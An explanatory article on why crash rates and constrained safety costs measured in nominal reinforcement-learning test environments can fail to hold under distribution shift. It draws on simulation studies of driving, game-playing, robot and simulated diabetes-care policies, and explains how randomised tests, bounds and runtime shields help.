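# Why reinforcement-learning safety results from familiar test environments may not hold elsewhere, and how randomised tests help

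## What does a crash rate measure?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, drones and simulated cars, and researchers have proposed it for choosing medical treatment. A half-trained controller makes many mistakes, so most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes what each action would do to a modelled car or patient. People usually want evidence that the finished controller is safe before they rely on it, often in the form of a crash rate, the share of test runs that end in a crash. Developers often measure this rate in the same simulated setting they trained in. Whether it holds for other roads, machines or patients depends on which test conditions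 it averages over.

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced for this kind of research, a car has to reach a destination through traffic. At each time step, the program driving the car receives 240 distance readings like those of a laser scanner, the car's speed and heading, and the positions of checkpoints along the route. It returns a steering command and an amount of acceleration or braking. The policy is the learned rule that turns these inputs into commands. The reward grows with forward progress and, more weakly, with speed. At the end of each drive, called an episode, the simulator adds 10 for arriving or subtracts 5 for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road. After training, Li and colleagues run the policy for many episodes and report the share in which the car reaches the destination (the success rate) and the share in which it hits another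 vehicle (the crash rate).

### A policy and a distribution

One drive may follow a straight road and another may include a roundabout, and traffic density and tyre grip can vary too. The context is everything that stays fixed through an episode or that the simulator draws at its start. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on earlier work to formalise this idea and applies it to policies that meet situations absent from their training. In its scheme, a context $c$ picks out one environment from a family and is fixed for the episode. It can alter the starting state, the observations, the reward and the way the world responds to actions. For a car, the context might include the city, the weather and the road surface. For a treatment policy, it is largely the patient, since patients react differently to the same drug.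 The policy may not observe the context directly. For example, a camera registers rain, but tyre grip has to be inferred from how the car slides.

Write $p_\pi(c)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ crashes during an episode with context $c$. This can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because other drivers may still behave randomly after the context is set. If contexts come from a distribution $q$, the crash rate is the average

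$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\big[\,p_\pi(c)\,\big].$$

Kirk and colleagues average reward over contexts in the same way. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) write the crash rate of an automated vehicle as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. They estimate it by the fraction of $n$ sampled tests that end in a crash. Their scenarios include every move of the surrounding cars. Averaging over those moves first gives $p_\pi(c)$, so the two expressions agree.

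Suppose a policy crashes in 1% of drives on dry roads and 20% on wet ones. Its overall crash rate is 1.95% if 5% of drives are wet and 10.5% if half are. The policy is the same in both cases, so the statement that it "has a crash rate of 2%" is incomplete without the distribution of road conditions. Training again with a different seed (the number that fixes the run's randomness) produces a different policy with its own crash rate, so Li and colleagues repeated each experiment with five seeds.

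A crash rate should also be reported with its unit. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, measures crashes against distance driven, including about 92 million miles in Phoenix alone up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the areas where it operates. The restriction to those areas corresponds to $q$. Comparing such a figure with a crash rate per episode requires knowing the average distance driven in an episode.

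### From the standard setting to deployment

The simplest choice of $q$, called the nominal environment, puts all its weight on one standard setting or on the handful used in training. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made an early, clean comparison between this and other tests. They built three versions of each of six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the first version, every physical parameter keeps its default value and only the starting state varies. In the second, the simulator redraws the parameters at every reset, uniformly from ranges around the defaults. In the third, it draws them from more extreme ranges on either side, to represent unusual cases that training never covered.

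Their second and third versions are randomised test environments, in which each episode gets a fresh context from a stated distribution. The tester has to choose and justify the ranges of that distribution. Held-out contexts are those the developer keeps out of training, and they may come from the training distribution or from another one. In Procgen, a set of video games that Kirk and colleagues use as an example, the usual protocol trains on 200 generated levels and tests on the full range of levels the generator can produce. The training levels are a sample from that range, so the test draws fresh levels from the same distribution. Moving from simulation to a real machine, by contrast, changes the distribution.

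Kirk and colleagues noted in 2021 that much reinforcement-learning research still scored policies on exactly the environment used in training. In *SafeDreamer* (2023), for example, a car trained and tested on the same MetaDrive road reached its destination in all ten test drives. This is encouraging but thin evidence about that road, and no evidence about any other. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) still describes evaluation as centred on expected reward in nominal test environments. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that the original test conditions of LIBERO, a benchmark for robot policies, closely resembled its training conditions. The new version changes the test conditions but keeps the task and the criterion for success.

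Deployment is the set of contexts that the policy encounters in use. Their distribution is the one that matters, but testers cannot sample from it at will. Some conditions change during an episode, so *LIBERO-Pro2.0* separates shifts set before the robot starts from interventions that occur while it is working. The formula above can still cover a sensor failure in the middle of a drive if the tester draws the failure's type and time at the start.

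The evaluation gap is the crash rate in a test or deployment distribution minus the crash rate in the nominal environment:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,q)=\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q)-\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q_{\text{nom}}).$$

The evaluation gap resembles the generalisation gap of Kirk and colleagues, which is training reward minus test reward. They point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The evaluation gap has the same weakness, because it is also zero for a car that crashes on every drive in every environment. It is therefore informative only next to the crash rates themselves.

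### Three ways for a safety claim to be wrong

Imagine a developer who trains a policy on 200 generated maps, runs $n$ test episodes on those same maps, and offers the observed crash fraction $\widehat{\mathrm{CR}}_n$ as the crash rate to expect in use. Let $q_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution that picks evenly among the 200 maps, $q$ the distribution from which the generator drew them, and $q_{\text{dep}}$ the distribution in deployment. Then

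$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q_{\text{dep}})-\widehat{\mathrm{CR}}_n
&=\big[\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q_{\text{train}})-\widehat{\mathrm{CR}}_n\big] && \text{too few episodes}\\
&\quad+\big[\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q)-\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q_{\text{train}})\big] && \text{training contexts versus fresh ones}\\
&\quad+\big[\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q_{\text{dep}})-\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q)\big] && \text{tested distribution versus deployment}
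\end{aligned}
$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is exact. In an invented example, the developer sees 3 crashes in 1,000 episodes, a rate of 0.3%. The true rate is 0.4% on the training maps, 2% on fresh maps from the same generator and 5% on real roads. The observed rate understates the real-road rate by 4.7 percentage points, of which 0.1 comes from the limited number of episodes, 1.6 from reusing the training maps and 3.0 from the difference between the generator's maps and real roads.

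Running more episodes shrinks only the first bracket. Its typical size is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true crash rate on the tested contexts and $n$ is the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halve it. A confidence bound limits only this error, not the other two. A million more drives on the 200 maps would make the developer very sure of the 0.4% crash rate, but only for those maps.

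The error in the second bracket arises because training fits the policy to the contexts it used. Li and colleagues saw a large gap between training and test performance when they trained on a single map, and the gap narrowed as they added maps. A tester can remove this error by drawing new maps for the test. Repeating episodes on a few new maps is a poor substitute for drawing many, because the result then depends on which few the generator happened to produce.

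For the third bracket, the tester needs evidence about deployment. Li and colleagues trained policies on generated maps, then tested them on scenarios recorded on real roads. Training on more generated maps improved results on unseen generated maps but not on the recorded scenarios. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training, is the standard way to prepare a policy for the real world, but *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) notes that it offers no safety guarantee at deployment.

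Any of the bracketed terms can be negative. When Li and colleagues trained policies on more than 100 real scenarios, the policies did slightly better on the test set than in training, possibly because people had hand-picked the test cases while the training cases included noisy and invalid ones. Terms of opposite sign can cancel, so one close match between a test figure and a deployment figure is weak evidence that each term is small.

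### Staying within a budget on average

In the driving example a crash subtracts 5 from the reward, about as much as five metres of progress earns, though a crash also ends the drive and forfeits whatever the car could still have gained. Safety here has a price that other rewards can outweigh. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out, the environment supplies a cost signal alongside the reward, for instance 1 for every time step in which the car touches something. If $R$ and $C$ are the total reward and total cost of an episode, training looks for

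$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost budget. Both expectations depend on a distribution of episodes, just as the crash rate does. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them under the true dynamics of the system, which the learner does not know. A policy that meets its budget in a simulator has met it for the simulator's dynamics.

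The constraint also applies to average cost, so single episodes can exceed the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a temperature limit in an industrial process. The method allows individual violations as long as their expected cost over many episodes stays below a threshold. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a numerical case. With a budget of 25, a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10 has a mean cost of 10 and meets the constraint, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. A policy could even exceed the budget in 96% of episodes and still meet the constraint. If its cost is 26 in 25 out of 26 episodes and 0 in the last, its mean is exactly 25. A widely used training method adjusts the penalty on cost according to the difference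 between the mean and $d$, so it treats two policies with equal means alike, however differently their costs are spread across episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming found that a mean cost can also hide severe episodes in trained policies. On one simulated navigation task, their own method had a mean cost of 20, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. On simulated running and hopping robots, however, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit, the same method usually kept even the worst tenth within budget.

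It can even limit their frequency if it is low enough. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step})\le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A mean of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain an unsafe step. A mean of 20 gives no such guarantee, because an upper bound of 20 on a probability rules nothing out. An engineer who wants few bad episodes can instead constrain their probability directly, by requiring the system to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write out both constraints and stress that they are not equivalent, although with a suitable cost, the constraint on the mean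 can imply the probabilistic one.

### Four measures that can disagree

Three invented policies each make 100 drives. Each step of contact has a cost of 1, the budget is 25, and any contact counts as a crash. The first policy brushes one traffic cone on every drive and always arrives. The second makes 99 drives without contact, but on the other it scrapes along a barrier for 500 steps and doesn't arrive. The third never leaves the starting line.

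| Policy | Crash rate | Mean cost | Budget-violation rate | Task-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushes a cone on every drive | 100% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| One long scrape in 100 drives | 1% | 5 | 1% | 1% |
| Never leaves the start | 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The first policy is safer than the second by mean cost, but less safe by crash rate. How a crash is defined matters as much as which measure is used. In MetaDrive's tests of unseen maps, a collision with another vehicle ends the episode, but in its safe-driving task the car carries on and the simulator adds 1 to the cost, so a single drive can contain many collisions. The *SafeDreamer* car that reached its destination in all ten test drives still had a mean cost of 2.2 per drive, from steps spent in collision or off the road.

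GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds the cost budget. They designed this combined measure with policies like the third in mind, which accumulate little cost because their episodes end almost at once. By this measure the stationary car fails every time, but the car that hits a cone on every drive never fails, because each collision fits within the budget.

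## Why can a policy that rarely crashes in training crash often elsewhere?

A policy can crash more often in use than in training for at least four reasons. The mix of easy and hard conditions may change. The policy may have memorised the layouts it trained on. A disturbance may push it into states it never visited in training. It may also operate so close to a safety limit that a small change in the physics takes it past that limit. Several of these can happen at once, but each produces a different pattern in test results and needs a different remedy.

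### A different mix of conditions

Take an invented warehouse robot that crashes in 0.1% of episodes on dry floors and 20% of episodes on wet ones. If a fraction $w$ of episodes have wet floors, its crash rate is

$$\mathrm{CR}(w)=(1-w)\times 0.1\%+w\times 20\%.$$

The overall crash rate is about 1.1% when 5% of floors are wet and about 8.1% when 40% are. If the test has no wet floors, the crash rate is 0.1% however many episodes the tester runs.

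If only the mix of floors has changed, the crash rate on each kind of floor should be the same in the test and in use. A developer can check this by reporting wet and dry results separately. If the two rates stay the same, the formula gives the crash rate at any site from its share of wet floors. The forecast is less precise when the test has little data on the rare condition. A test of 1,000 episodes with 5% wet floors contains about 50 wet ones, so the estimated 20% crash rate on wet floors has a typical error of almost 6 percentage points. That makes the forecast for a site with 40% wet floors uncertain by more than 2 points.

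### Behaviour fitted to the training layouts

If the robot crashes more often on dry floors in a new warehouse, the share of wet floors cannot explain the increase. One possible cause is that training favours whatever behaviour earned reward on a finite set of layouts. Suppose the left-hand aisle is clear in every training warehouse with a blue wall. A policy that turns left at blue walls then earns as much reward as one that looks for obstacles, so the training reward does not favour looking. But the policy that turns left will crash in a warehouse where the left-hand aisle at a blue wall is blocked.

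In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) gave a formal explanation for such failures. A policy may observe the whole current state and still lack information it needs, because a limited set of training conditions does not determine how new ones will work. The policy must therefore act under partial information, and algorithms that ignore this uncertainty can fail in new conditions. Their ensemble-based alternative generalised better on the Procgen games than the methods of the time.

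If policies memorise their training layouts, they should do worse on new layouts even when the same generator produces both, and this gap should shrink as the number of training layouts grows. Early experiments with video games fit both predictions. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than a random policy on new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied the number of training levels in CoinRun, a platform game, while keeping the amount of training constant. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The paper that introduced Procgen, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), found that policies needed as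 many as 10,000 levels to close the gap, while the usual protocol provides 200. These experiments measured game scores rather than crashes, so the thresholds do not transfer to robots. However, the driving policies in MetaDrive also generalised better as their number of training maps grew.

### States the policy never visits

A policy can also fail on a layout it was trained on. Once it has learned a good route or a steady way of walking, it visits much the same states in every episode. Later training and nominal testing concentrate on those states, so its behaviour after a small push is largely untested.

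*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem in Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns reward the first time it covers each line segment of a grid, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches the player. The standard game always starts the same way and has no randomness, so a fixed policy retraces the same path. Witty and colleagues built a version of the game that let them alter the board, then trained deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate.

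In one demonstration, researchers filled in a single line segment before the start. This left the player slightly closer to completing the level, but its reward fell about tenfold. In the full experiments, they filled one to four segments, added a segment, moved the player's starting position, shifted an enemy by up to 20 steps along its track, or removed up to four enemies. Filled segments and new starting positions hurt performance most. The player mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before the player had covered one segment.

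To check whether the altered boards were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate policy on each kind of alteration. The policy trained with filled segments earned 77% of the baseline reward, and the one trained with random starting positions earned 90%, so the original policy's collapse on those boards was mostly a failure to generalise. With enemies removed, even the policy trained that way earned only 14%, so the comparison is uninformative there. The policies trained with added segments and with shifted enemies earned 94% and 74% respectively.

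An altered board is a new context. Witty and colleagues created new states on the standard board by handing control to the policy partway through games played by people or other trained policies, or after 10 or 20 random actions. The network always overestimated the reward to come in these states and on the altered boards. On its usual path, its errors were small and were too high about as often as too low. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the reward in games taken over from people and on the altered boards. This supports the explanation, because the random actions widened the range of states in training without changing the game. The study covers only one game and one family of algorithms.

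In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested the same idea on simulated walking robots. They trained ten policies with each of four algorithms on each of four robots, 160 in all. They then let one policy take over from another in the middle of a successful run, with the environment unchanged, and counted a failure if the simulator ended the episode, for instance because the robot fell. The results below are for PPO, a widely used training algorithm. In these results, the policies that swapped control differed only in their training seeds.

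| Simulated robot | Failures continuing from own states | Failures taking over from another PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (two legs, hardest to balance) | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Each humanoid policy kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, so a policy that took over from another had to move the robot out of the other's posture and into its own. The four-legged robot is much harder to tip over, so unfamiliar states did little harm. Different policies' states barely overlapped, which makes a handover a bigger change than a light push, so these figures probably overstate the effect of small disturbances. When Lan and colleagues restarted training episodes from states the policy had reached earlier, failures after handover fell by more than a factor of three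 in most settings, and ordinary performance did not suffer.

Much larger and newer robot policies show a similar weakness. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Most such policies learn largely from recorded demonstrations, which also cover a narrow set of states. The tests began partway through a task, after an error such as a lost grip. On LIBERO tasks, all six policies succeeded in at least 85% of attempts from the standard start, but the best recovered in only 64.4% of the disrupted attempts. The policy with the highest standard score, 98.8%, recovered in 48%. The benchmark excludes the easiest and hardest scenarios, so these figures do not estimate how often policies recover from ordinary errors. They do show that a high score from the standard start does not reliably predict which policy recovers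 best.

If a policy crashes because disturbances put it in states it did not visit in training, its crash rate should depend heavily on how often it is disturbed. Suppose a robot falls in 80% of episodes that include a push. If 0.1% of simulated episodes include a push, these falls add 0.08 percentage points to its crash rate, which a tester could easily overlook. If 10% of episodes include a push once the robot is in use, they add 8 points.

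### Running close to the limit

Constrained reinforcement learning can favour policies that use up their safety budget. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved this for problems with finitely many states and actions in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the budget, every best policy within the budget has a mean cost equal to that budget.

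The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose the budget is 25, a cautious policy has a mean cost of 5 and a reward of 50, and a fast one has a mean cost of 65 and a reward of 90. Using the fast policy in a third of episodes gives a mean cost of 25 and a reward of about 63. Using it less often gives a lower reward and a mean cost below the budget. Mixing in a policy with a higher reward improves any policy that stays below its budget in the same way, so such a policy cannot be the best one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) had already proved a similar result for a slightly broader class of policies in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They concluded that the optimal policy is vulnerable, since any disturbance that raises its mean cost breaks the constraint.

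Trained policies are often not optimal. Fan and colleagues note that standard methods tend to leave part of the budget unused, and they designed their own method to use the rest. An ordinary policy's margin may therefore be an unintended result of imperfect training, and better optimisation can remove it.

A robot that can only just stop in time during training may crash after a small change in its environment. A robot moving at speed $v$ on a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If it detects obstacles 1 metre ahead and $\mu$ is 0.6, it can travel at up to 3.43 metres per second without hitting them. A policy rewarded for speed will tend towards that speed. If friction then falls by 10%, the robot needs 1.11 metres to stop and hits every obstacle it meets. A braking delay of a tenth of a second would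 add another 0.34 metres. Both 3.43 and 2.5 metres per second give a crash rate of zero in the nominal environment, but at 2.5 metres per second the robot would still stop within 0.84 metres if both changes happened together.

A policy with thin margins should therefore have a crash rate that stays flat over small changes and then climbs steeply. Costs that count violations can jump in the same way. In the running tasks of Tetteh and Fleming, a robot that stays just under the speed limit for 1,000 steps has a cost of 0, but one that runs slightly over the limit throughout would have a cost of 1,000.

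Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated robots to move among hazards in three environments, with cost budgets of 5, 8 and 25. They then varied the robots' mass and friction between half and one and a half times the training values, in 64 combinations. Policies trained without added disturbances had mean costs of 805, 863 and 537 in the worst combination. Adding random noise to the actions during training reduced the worst cost in the first environment from 805 to 2.3 at one noise level, but raised it in the third from 537 to 859 at another. They trained only one batch of policies, so these results cannot establish which noise level is best. Thin safety margins may not fully explain the high costs, because halving the friction can also take a robot into states it has never visited.

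*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of how a safety margin can reduce reward during training. On a simulated running robot, every method it compared was safe during training, but the one trained under perturbed dynamics earned less reward at that stage. In a later test with milder perturbations, that method kept its peak cost under the threshold and earned the most reward.

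### How far apart can two crash rates be?

A simple bound limits how much the crash rate can change when the distribution of contexts changes from $q$ to $q'$. The total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,q')=\tfrac12\sum_c |q(c)-q'(c)|.$$

At worst, the policy never crashes in the contexts that lose probability and always crashes in those that gain it. Hence

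$$|\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q')-\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q)|\le \mathrm{TV}(q,q').$$

The same reasoning covers changes in the dynamics if the distance is measured between distributions of whole episodes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses this version to bound how much the probability of a fixed event can differ between a training and a test environment.

For the warehouse robot, moving from 5% to 40% wet floors gives a distance of 0.35, so the bound allows a crash rate of up to 36.1%, although the true rate is 8.1%. The bound is especially weak when crashes are rare. If the crash rate in training is 0.1%, a distance of only 0.01 allows a rate of up to 1.1%, eleven times as high. To guarantee that the rate no more than doubles, a developer would have to show that the distance is at most 0.001. Small differences in dynamics also add up over an episode. If the simulated and real distributions of the next state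 differ by 0.001 at every step, the distance between the distributions of 1,000-step episodes can reach 0.63. This is one reason why results from even a close simulator can be misleading.

A bound on ratios suits rare crashes better. If no context is more than $k$ times as common in $q'$ as in $q$, then

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q')\le k\,\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q).$$

Wet floors become eight times as common in the example, so the crash rate can be at most 8 × 1.095%, or 8.8%, which is close to the true 8.1%. But if the original test had no wet floors, the ratio is infinite and this bound is useless. The total variation bound still gives a number, but that number comes entirely from assuming that the robot might crash on every wet floor.

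*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) combines the two approaches for a related problem, in which a policy's results may differ between an approximate model and the reference environment. Its bound allows for each situation becoming more frequent, up to a limit, and adds the probability that the policy reaches a situation whose frequency has increased beyond that limit. If training had no wet floors and 40% of episodes in deployment have them, this added term is at least 0.4, and more dry-floor data cannot reduce it. The paper does not claim that this probability can always be estimated from a finite dataset.

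A tester who expects a shift can adjust the reported figure for it. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) recommends this over reporting a deliberately loose bound, although it finds that tighter bounds are more sensitive to shifts. The adjustment can be too cautious. When the true noise was smaller than the simulated noise, the paper's formula still predicted that confidence would fall, but it rose.

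### When a nominal result carries over

A low crash rate in training is good evidence about deployment when deployment contains the same contexts in similar proportions. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) formalises this condition for robot policies. With high probability over the sampled training environments, its bound on average cost holds for every test distribution within a stated divergence of the training distribution. With the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bound does not cover test distributions that include contexts training could never have produced. The developer still needs evidence that deployment falls within the chosen limit.

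Test results can carry over to contexts that were not tested if the policy's behaviour changes smoothly between contexts. A test with friction fixed at 0.60 and a deployment with friction fixed at 0.59 have a total variation distance of 1, because they share no context, yet most robots would brake almost identically in both. If the crash probability changes by at most $L$ for each unit of friction, the two crash rates differ by at most $0.01L$. Liu and colleagues derived a comparable bound for errors in what a policy observes. In their bound, the maximum amount by which the cost can exceed its budget shrinks towards zero as the errors become smaller, or as the policy's actions become less sensitive to them. The smoothness argument does not apply to the robot driving at 3.43 metres per second, because its crash probability jumps as soon as friction drops below 0.60.

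Spare margin keeps a policy away from such jumps. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), learned controllers for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart also decide how long to wait before the next command, backed up by a shield that checks for unsafe actions at runtime. When the mass was 30% below its nominal value, a classical controller that relied on the nominal model failed on two of the tasks. The learned controllers remained stable because they could give up some efficiency and send commands more often. On the pole-balancing task, their average wait fell by 37% to 0.201 seconds. Training with masses varied by up to 40% removed the sensitivity with almost no loss of nominal performance. However, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that policies trained in simulation with domain randomisation can still behave unsafely on real machines.

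## How large is the gap in simulation experiments?

Early experiments with unseen game levels mostly measured reward, which a policy can miss without doing harm, for instance by running out of time. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, counted dangerous failures separately. Their simplest task was a 5 × 5 grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping onto the lava, and 0 for using up the 50 allowed steps. They treated a timeout as an acceptable failure and stepping onto lava as a catastrophe. The same generator produced the training and test grids.

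Deep Q-networks that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes considerably. So did adding a blocker, a classifier trained on past experience to recognise moves that led straight into lava. At test time, the blocker rejected those moves, and the agent tried its next choice instead. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the plain network, possibly because the blocker also rejected safe moves.

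The same researchers then used a version of the platform game CoinRun in which lava was the only hazard. For each of four training sets, of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, they trained five PPO policies. Combining the five policies hardly reduced catastrophes on new levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this differs from the grid result because lava on the grid comes one step after the mistake, whereas a CoinRun player lands in lava several steps after jumping and cannot avoid it once in the air. When the policies had trained on 10 levels, their disagreement did help to predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, when there might still be time to act, and less with more training levels.

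### One simulated patient, then nine others

Constrained reinforcement learning sets a separate limit on safety violations during training, so its policies might hold up better in new conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained algorithms on simulated diabetes care. The policy receives data on glucose, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body, and it recommends insulin doses and meals. It does not receive data on how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs food.

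The study covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump, each in children, adolescents and adults. In each of these nine groups, every algorithm trained on a single patient, and the resulting policy then treated nine others without further learning. Patients within a group differ widely. The simulated adults, for example, weigh between 63 and 111 kilograms.

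Time in range is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The risk index also reflects how far glucose strays. For a glucose level $G$ it is

$$r=10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big)\big]^2,$$

averaged over the episode. It is zero near 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either edge of the range. Low glucose is the more acute danger, so the index climbs faster on that side, reaching 22.5 at 50 mg/dL but only 11.6 at 200.

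| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
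| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe performance. Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patient, but none met either on new patients. With PPO-Lagrangian, time outside the range rose from about 3.5 hours a day on the training patient to 6 on new patients. Changing the patient affected time in range more than the choice among these seven algorithms did. The best and worst differed by 6.6 percentage points on the training patient, while the smallest drop on new patients was 8.4 points.

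PCPO is the exception, doing slightly better on new patients than on the ones it was trained on. It controlled glucose badly everywhere, so its performance had little room to fall.

The drop may not come entirely from the new patients. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes seven, and errors can build up over a week. Testing the policies on the training patient for seven days would separate the two effects. Some of the new patients may also be harder to treat. Policies trained on those patients would show whether they are, as in the Amidar experiments, but the study didn't include any. Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient, which is about as narrow as training can be, to represent a shortage of patient data, so a drop of about 10 points may not be typical of policies trained on many patients.

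### What a shield recovered

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that adjusts the policy's recommendations without retraining it. A learned glucose model adapts to the patient's recent history and predicts the effect of combining each of the policy's preferred insulin doses with each meal option. If predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, or rises above an upper threshold that is under 180, the shield makes that recommendation less likely. When measured glucose is below 60, it blocks insulin and calls for emergency carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80, it does not adjust the policy's recommendations, because small prediction errors in that range could trigger repeated unnecessary corrections.

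The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the prediction period. Then, if the lowest predicted value is at least $70+\varepsilon$, the true value stays at or above 70 with at least the same probability. This guarantee depends on the model's accuracy on the new patient, which a shift in physiology can also reduce. It covers only recommendations that pass the check, and the shield makes the others less likely but doesn't rule them out.

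The table below shows the shield's effect in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in time in range, where an increase is better. The second is the change in glucose variability (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean), where a decrease is better.

| Algorithm | Type 1 with pump | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | −0.2 / −0.7 | +4.2 / +0.5 | +3.7 / −3.9 |
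| FOCOPS | +3.1 / −4.3 | +3.5 / −0.4 | +5.4 / −1.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 / −2.6 | +13.5 / −6.7 | +5.2 / −2.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 / −3.2 | +14.2 / −5.5 | +4.5 / +4.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 / −1.2 | +8.0 / 0.0 | +11.8 / −7.3 |
| RCPO | +6.9 / −3.9 | +12.7 / −0.8 | +0.9 / +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 / −0.4 | +4.1 / −0.8 | +0.7 / +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 / −3.6 | +2.0 / −0.1 | +2.9 / −0.5 |

Only 2 of these 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type met both the 80% limit and the risk limit without the shield, compared with 14 with it. For type 2 patients with a pump, CPO with the shield reached a time in range of 95% and PPO-Lagrangian 93%, over the same seven-day episodes. Good control was therefore possible, which suggests that much of the shortfall in that group came from the policies rather than from harder patients or longer episodes.

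With three algorithms, the shield made glucose less steady in patients without a pump. With TRPO-Lagrangian, it increased time in range by less than one point but increased variability by 5.5 points. Clinical studies link large swings in glucose to complications independently of time in range, so this trade-off may not benefit the patient.

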